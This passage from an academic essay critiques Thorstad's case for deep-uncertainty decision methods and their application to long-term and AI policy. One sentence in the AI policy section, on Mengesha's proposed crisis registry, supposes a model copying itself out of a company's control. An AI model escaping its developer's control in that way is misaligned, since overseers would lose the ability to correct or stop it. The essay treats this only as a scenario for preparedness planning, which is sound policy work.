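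Jochen Reb, Shenghua Luan and Gigerenzer, a co-author of that paper, argue more generally in *Smart Heuristics for Individuals, Teams, and Organizations* (2022) that organisations mostly face uncertainty that nobody can reduce to calculable risks, and that simple heuristics are often the best response to it. RDM's developers start from nearly the opposite view. Lempert and colleagues say decision tools are useful partly because human judgment has "bugs", such as people's use of heuristics that don't suit their situation.

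Thorstad uses less-is-more effects to defend DMDU methods against Bayesian models, but the clearest examples of these effects support the kind of simple rule that he thinks institutions will often find inadequate. He grants in a note that less-is-more effects show heuristics can be appropriate at high stakes, so high stakes alone are not a reason to reject the toolbox. He needs some reason to think that DMDU methods would do better on the Thames than a simple rule, such as building for the largest rise that any reputable model projects.

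It isn't clear that the decomposition favours large simulation exercises. RDM does avoid one source of variance, because its analysts don't rely on a single estimate of each uncertain input, which might have come out differently with slightly different data. But they run every future through the same system model or a few models. If the model leaves out an important process, the error recurs in all 24,000 runs, and adding more runs doesn't correct it. Scenario planners, who consider three futures and estimate very little, are closer to the cases in which simpler methods have done better.

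The bias-variance decomposition doesn't count against Bayesian models as such. A Bayesian with few data can accept some bias in return for lower variance by using a model with few inputs or giving more weight to prior assumptions. The decomposition also describes average error over many possible samples from a stable pattern. Investors have decades of monthly returns, but the Thames planners had no sample of past centuries with comparable warming, so the less-is-more argument applies to them only by analogy. It gives them a good reason to distrust an elaborate forecast, but a much weaker reason to choose RDM.

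### The missing track record

If the theoretical defences don't settle whether institutions have good reason to use DMDU methods, the methods' results might. Thorstad says the case for these methods draws partly on their track records with institutions' problems, but he doesn't describe any.

His earlier paper with Mogensen explains why that is difficult. Philosophers may be able to work out by reflection whether a criterion of rightness is correct, but whether a heuristic works depends on contingent facts about the people who use it and the problems they face. A heuristic therefore needs evidence of success. RDM is a recent tool for policies whose effects will unfold over many decades, so there is no such evidence yet. Lempert and three co-authors conceded in 2006 that whether RDM leads to better decisions than traditional approaches "must be empirically tested".

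Mogensen and Thorstad consider two replies. The first is that traditional methods have often failed under deep uncertainty. They answer that this doesn't favour RDM over other existing methods or ones not yet invented. The second is that RDM is the kind of method that ought to work, given what psychologists know about human judgment. They answer that people know very little about which kinds of decision procedure succeed over such long periods, and that if they knew more, they wouldn't be so deeply uncertain.

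They concluded that the appeal of robust satisficing has to rest mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable, and they tried to support it by comparing it with approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. By interpreting DMDU methods as heuristics, Thorstad gives up much of that support for the methods as a whole and has to provide evidence for them. The later paper doesn't return to this problem.

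The demand may be too strict for DMDU methods in general, because not all of their applications last a century. A water agency learns within a decade or two whether its reservoirs were adequate. Researchers could apply rival methods to old decisions, using only the information available at the time, and compare the results. Mogensen and Thorstad leave room for indirect evidence of this sort. It would give weaker support for using RDM on policies meant to last for centuries than on reservoirs, because RDM's users would have to assume that what works over twenty years also works over two hundred.

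### What experiments have measured

So far, researchers have mostly tested how people use these tools. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a fishery management strategy that met several objectives under considerable uncertainty. Participants could explore a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. The task was deliberately hard. According to Lempert, only about a quarter of the options were close to the best available trade-offs between the objectives, and only 5% were robust to the worst cases.

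Participants who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to these participants paying more attention to worst-case futures.

This is evidence that the format of an analysis changes decisions. But the researchers counted robust choices, so their result won't convince someone who doubts the value of robustness that the tool improves decisions. Considering the worst case helps when people would otherwise neglect it, unless the worst case is so unlikely that guarding against it wastes money.

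The experiment also gives little support to Thorstad's argument about search. He thinks much of what is new in DMDU methods is how they help people find options. The project behind the experiment began with a similar idea. Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* describes previous work suggesting that scenario planning helps people restructure decisions by designing additional, more adaptive options. But the two groups in the experiment explored the options similarly and differed in what they chose. The tool supplied the options, so the results might be different if participants had to invent their own.

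Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied scenario discovery, the technique that reduced 16 inputs to three in the California water study. In two experiments they tested a refinement in which analysts combine several inputs into one, which can make the description of a policy's failures simpler and more accurate. Users preferred the refined descriptions mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. Population growth and water use per person, for instance, combine naturally into demand, unlike population growth and rainfall. In interviews, experts found traditional scenarios easier to understand and more useful for setting out a problem. They thought the computer-generated ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between them. These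 results concern preferences and perceived usefulness, which may have little to do with whether people make better decisions.

Scenario planning is much older, but the evidence for it is not much better. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether it affects managers' judgment, all of them with students. Two measured its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made people less susceptible to how a question was framed and led them to rate their own decisions more highly. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied people working in four companies and found that they tended to shift towards more intuitive styles of decision-making afterwards. This is surprising, because the method is supposed to make managers examine their assumptions, though intuitive decisions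 are not necessarily worse.

### How general the methods are

Thorstad's thesis also requires the methods to be rational across a wide range of problems. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025) observes that nobody had systematically assessed whether DMDU methods suit complex decisions, in which several uncertain conditions interact and measures can reinforce or undermine one another. For example, a flood wall might encourage people to build homes behind it, and so raise the damage from any flood that gets over it. The study sets two structural criteria for handling such problems and uses a stylised case to check a representative set of methods against them. It then extends an existing classification of DMDU methods to cover complexity, so that planners can consider it when selecting or adapting a method. This suggests that DMDU methods are too varied to recommend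 as a group. The criteria test what a method can represent, so a method could meet them and still lead to bad decisions.

In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) catalogued 16 software tools and 28 guides, games and other resources, and found that most of the tools were not specific to any sector. This is good evidence that the methods, unlike Cisco's rule about engineers, can be applied widely. However, the guidance leaned towards water management, the tools still had trouble with large problems, and policymakers had been slow to adopt the methods. Planners can coherently apply DMDU methods to almost anything, but Thorstad expects institutions to learn from experience which heuristics to trust, and much of the practical experience with these methods comes from rivers, reservoirs and coasts.

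## What follows for long-term policy and AI policy

Thorstad draws no conclusion about longtermism or AI in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. The link to long-term policy comes from two papers he wrote with Mogensen. *Tough enough?* asks whether robust satisficing is a sound norm for policies whose effects could last hundreds or thousands of years. It lists AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology among the threats that call for such policies. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) asks how people should decide if the far future matters most and they can't foresee it. Neither paper works through a decision about AI. Other writers have extended DMDU methods to AI policy, mostly as proposals.

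### Do the probabilities come back?

Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about Broome's best guesses also applies to rules designed for people who have no single set of probabilities. Philosophers picture such a person as a committee, with one member for each set of probabilities that the evidence allows. The Liberal rule permits any option that at least one member ranks first. It would permit the low Thames wall, which has the lowest expected cost under only about 5% of the possible sets of probabilities. The Conservative rule permits only what every member ranks first, so it would permit none of the three walls. The Hurwicz rule uses only each option's best and worst expected values. Suppose two climate taxes did equally well when markets worked perfectly and equally badly when they failed completely. The rule would rate them the same, even if one did far better under moderate failures.

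Someone who applies robust satisficing counts the members instead, and favours the option that is good enough according to the largest share of them. But the committee has infinitely many members, so planners need a measure, a way of saying how large one part of it is compared with another. An even measure looks very much like a probability that each member is right. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out where that leads. If $\mu$ gives the probability that each assignment $p$ is correct, the probability of any event $H$ is just the average

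$$P(H) = \int p(H)\, d\mu(p).$$

Even weights give each of the three sea-level rises a probability of one third, which is a single set of probabilities of the kind the planners said they couldn't name. They might as well have calculated expected costs, which are 9.7 for the low wall, 5.3 for the middle wall and 6 for the high wall.

Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively answer that the measure isn't a probability. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Philosophers such as James Joyce hold that the right response to ambiguous evidence is to keep the whole set of probability assignments, and that no single member is the correct one. If so, there is no chance that a given member is correct, and nothing to average. In a talk on the paper, Mogensen said they are "not totally sure" how persuasive this is. One problem is that DMDU researchers often call the probabilities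 "unknown", which suggests that one assignment is correct. Another is that RDM analysts usually count futures, not probability assignments, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to escape there because exactly one future will happen.

The problem disappears if some option is good enough in every future, because its share is then 100% under any measure. The middle wall with stronger foundations was such an option, since its regret never exceeded 3. When every option fails in some future, the result can depend on how analysts describe the futures. If they split the large rise into one version with frequent storms and one without, large rises make up two futures in four instead of one in three. A wall that fails in large rises then looks worse, although nobody has learned anything new about the sea. Planners who use robust satisficing as part of a heuristic can check for this by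 trying several ways of counting futures. The problem is much more serious for someone who treats robust satisficing as a criterion of rightness, because which wall is right shouldn't depend on how an analyst describes the futures.

### Approval voting and fixed thresholds

Robustness alone doesn't explain why planners should settle for "good enough", because Starr's criterion is also robust and it counts the assignments on which an option is best. Mogensen and Thorstad compare Starr's criterion to plurality voting, in which each committee member votes for a single favourite, and robust satisficing to approval voting, in which each member votes for every option she finds acceptable.

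Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combination wins. But if the ballot has two combinations, one with a more generous subsidy, and their supporters divide evenly, each gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who approved of one combination would presumably approve of both.

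Policies are especially prone to vote-splitting because analysts can divide almost any policy into variants. Under Starr's criterion, the middle Thames wall wins with about 62% of assignments, against 33% for the high wall. If a contractor offered two nearly identical versions of the middle wall, each cheapest on half of those assignments, each version would get 31% and the high wall would win.

Approval voting solves this only if a voter's approval of one option doesn't depend on which others are available. Approval based on regret violates that condition, because regret compares each option with the best one available. With all three walls available, only the middle wall stayed within the regret limit of 4. The table shows the regrets of the remaining two walls if the planners drop the low wall.

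| | Small rise | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle wall, low wall available | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| High wall, low wall available | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle wall, low wall dropped | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| High wall, low wall dropped | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The high wall now passes too, though its cost hasn't changed. Planners who minimize maximum regret would even switch from the middle wall to the high one. Climate researchers still use that rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain inputs within each model structure, but not over the structures themselves, and then picks the policy whose largest regret across the structures is smallest.

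Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold, which stays the same whichever options are available. If planners count any total cost up to 6 as good enough, the high wall meets the threshold in all three futures, the middle wall in two and the low wall in one. Removing the low wall doesn't change the results for the other two. RDM's developers defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish in retrospect, but Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than protection against spoilers.

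They add that a fixed threshold suits catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they found out it was too late to prevent. That is right about the word "catastrophe", but it doesn't show that fixed thresholds lead to better choices. If the same disaster is inevitable in some future, every option fails the fixed threshold and has zero regret there, so neither measure distinguishes between the options. The measures disagree when one policy barely prevents a disaster and another barely fails to. The second policy's regret may be small, but only the first passes the threshold. Here the fixed threshold is clearly better.

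Like a regret limit, the threshold has to be set in the right place. The high wall costs exactly 6 in every future, so if the planners lower the limit to 5.9, the wall goes from passing in every future to passing in none. The analogy with approval voting doesn't help them choose the limit. The line is fairly obvious for human extinction, but not for a policy that trades slower economic growth against fewer cyberattacks. Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that plurality voting isn't the only rival to approval voting. Some voting systems use no approval threshold, and one of them might be better than both.

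### Deciding when the far future matters most

*Heuristics for clueless agents* begins with the longtermist claim that, in most cases, effects on the long-term future make up the vast majority of an option's expected value. The argument is that humanity could last 100 trillion years if it spread to other worlds, so even a tiny change in its prospects could outweigh everything that happens this century. But people are usually clueless about these effects, which means they don't know whether an action makes the far future better or worse, or by how much.

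Thorstad and Mogensen see two problems here, even for a decision as small as when to get up. One is paralysis. If nearly all the value of getting up early lies in effects that nobody can estimate, it is unclear how a rational person could choose. The other is demandingness, since modeling those effects properly would take several years.

They reject several solutions. Gathering evidence takes time and is itself an action with unknown long-term effects. If people relied on a best guess at the probabilities, their choice would depend on differences they can't reliably judge, such as that between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-14}$. Ignoring very small probabilities requires a cut-off, and people can't tell whether the probabilities they face fall below it. It also isn't safe to assume that the unknown effects cancel out. People usually have some evidence about them, such as a reason to think that early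 risers get more done, and it would be a surprising coincidence if that evidence balanced exactly. The assumption may be plausible when someone has no evidence either way, as when helping a stranger across the road.

Their own answer starts from three cases. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather substantial evidence, compare many options and build detailed models of how projects aimed at the far future would affect it. Someone with five hundred dollars should let a larger organisation decide if possible, and otherwise do the same work hurriedly with much simpler models. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and choose quickly based on the short-term consequences.

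These three verdicts concern how to decide, and they can be clear even when nobody knows what to do. Thorstad and Mogensen illustrate the difference with Frank, who follows mysterious voices and buys the shares that maximise his expected utility. He makes the right investment but decides irrationally. Thorstad and Mogensen explain the verdicts by the stakes, the resources that deciding takes and the bias-variance trade-off. A model of the far future needs many inputs, relies on assumptions about things like the speed of space travel, and cannot be tested against observations. Including long-term effects may therefore make a decision worse.

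It is hard to combine this with Thorstad's later defence of heuristics by their expected utility. Suppose we split the value of whatever a procedure $d$ leads to into short-term value $S(d)$ and long-term value $L(d)$. Its overall score is then

$$E[S(d)] + E[L(d)] - C(d),$$

where $C(d)$ is the cost of deciding. Someone who decides quickly whether to get up may save ten minutes of thought. But if $L(d)$ makes up nearly all the value, the saving matters only if quick and slow decisions have almost the same expected long-term value, and a clueless person doesn't know that they do. She is as clueless about procedures as she was about actions. To assume that the difference cancels out would be to make the move that Thorstad and Mogensen rejected.

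Thorstad and Mogensen could reply that thinking about long-term effects matters only if it helps people choose better ones. Someone with no skill at predicting these effects loses nothing by ignoring them, however large they are. This is plausible for a decision like getting out of bed, but the reply works only if the skill is almost exactly zero. They cite a calculation in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives 1% credence to generous estimates of the future population. On that basis, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. With that many lives at stake, even the slightest skill would justify much more than ten minutes of thought, and the problem of demandingness would return.

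Alternatively, they could deny that procedures need a justification from expected utility. In 2020 they rejected two ways of deriving rational procedures from rational actions and conjectured that others would fail too. But then the three verdicts would rest largely on intuition. Most people surely agree about getting out of bed, but perhaps because they don't believe that the far future dominates such decisions. If so, their agreement is evidence against the longtermist claim. The donor with a billion dollars is in a better position because she can test rival procedures on questions that resolve within a few years, though the results would be weak evidence about the far future.

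### Proposals and results in AI policy

*AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five ways AI could develop. In "Plateau", progress slows, while in "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own research and improve faster and faster. The other three futures involve a few dominant companies, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. The same policy could be essential in one of these futures and counterproductive in another. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise argues that governments can't depend on one forecast of progress through 2030. It is less clear how they should decide instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved which decision-making approaches could support trade-offs,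 such as whether to deploy a system, when many effects are hard to quantify.

Some writers recommend robust decision-making, including Mengesha (2026), who proposes it in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* as an alternative to contested forecasts. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how different organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would maintain a library of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans, and a company might forfeit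 a bond if it failed to act as promised.

Mengesha shares the RDM developers' hope that people who disagree about probabilities can still coordinate their actions. But the registry would mainly be used to compare plans, so it resembles scenario planning more than RDM. Mengesha reports no modelling results and warns that organisations might file plans they don't intend to carry out.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also proposes that governments work out what capabilities they would need in a broad set of AI crises, and give priority to those that are useful in many futures or that protect against the most severe ones at low cost. It recommends RDM as one method for this, with a review whenever agreed warning signs appear. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States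 should aim to avoid strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever course development takes, and to keep its long-term options open. Both proposals give special weight to the worst outcomes, as a fixed threshold for catastrophe would, but a simple count of the futures in which a policy does well would not.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Participants responded to a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Such exercises can expose gaps in institutions, but ten runs of one scenario can't show how well a policy would work across many scenarios.

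CFG compared policies across its five futures. Evaluators assessed more than forty options for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and robustness, stated their confidence in each and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty, including a unified European capital market and pay close to industry levels for AI experts in government. These results are expert judgments, not simulation output. The evaluators also assessed the options one at a time, although CFG warns against picking individual measures from the list because they depend on one another. If the measures are robust only in combination, they need to be tested together.

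CFG's approach may also exclude drastic measures. Suppose a strict limit on training new models prevented disaster in Takeoff but wasted money in the other four futures. The limit would rank low if policies were judged by the number of futures in which they do well, and CFG says it put robust, tractable options ahead of highly scenario-specific or politically difficult ones. Someone with a fixed threshold for catastrophe might still choose the limit if no other policy met that threshold in Takeoff and the waste elsewhere was tolerable.

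### When the methods suit a regulator or a laboratory

Thorstad's conditions only partly fit AI institutions. The stakes are high enough, and a regulator usually has to consult people who disagree. But a regulator may lack the ability that DMDU methods require, and CFG says all its recommendations need in-house technical expertise, which governments would first have to hire. A large AI company has the staff and computers, but its decisions may be less collective. Mengesha also points out that companies have competitive reasons to hide what they know from regulators and from each other.

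Institutions also have trouble learning from their policies. AI policies give feedback sooner than sea walls do, but the technology may have changed by the time anyone can use that feedback. Mengesha adds that institutions can't safely learn by trial and error if the errors might be catastrophic.

RDM can also be too slow. The Colorado River study took two years, and a company that discovers a dangerous capability just before a release may have only days. RDM suits slower decisions, such as what companies must report or which emergency capacities a government should build. Its users could also do the analysis in advance and turn the results into a few rules for emergencies. Mengesha describes rules of this kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have, which commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. These rules resemble Eisenhardt's simple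 rules more than RDM. They are quick to apply, but someone has to find out beforehand in which futures they fail.

To do that by simulation, analysts would need a model of how companies, governments and users respond to one another. The Thames planners could use physics to relate sea level to flooding. With AI, people disagree about the basic structure of the model, including whether automated research would speed up progress or run into some other limit. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, a paper about global change in general, Lempert (2025) recommends using several models when even experts are sure to be surprised. This helps if the models differ on the disputed points, but not if they share a mistake.

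Analysts must also decide which futures are plausible enough to include. A reply in the discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an online introduction to these methods, accepts that focusing on "hyper-unrealistic worst cases" would be counterproductive. But some people would put Takeoff in that category, while others consider it likely. Leaving it out means treating its probability as zero, but if analysts include it and require every policy to be good enough in every future, it can decide the result even if it is very unlikely. Analysts can at least show how including it changes the recommendation.

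Whoever sets the standard of "good enough" strongly influences the result of the analysis. A company that picks its own threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that its preferred release date meets. A regulator has more reason to trust the analysis if the threshold was public before the simulations began.
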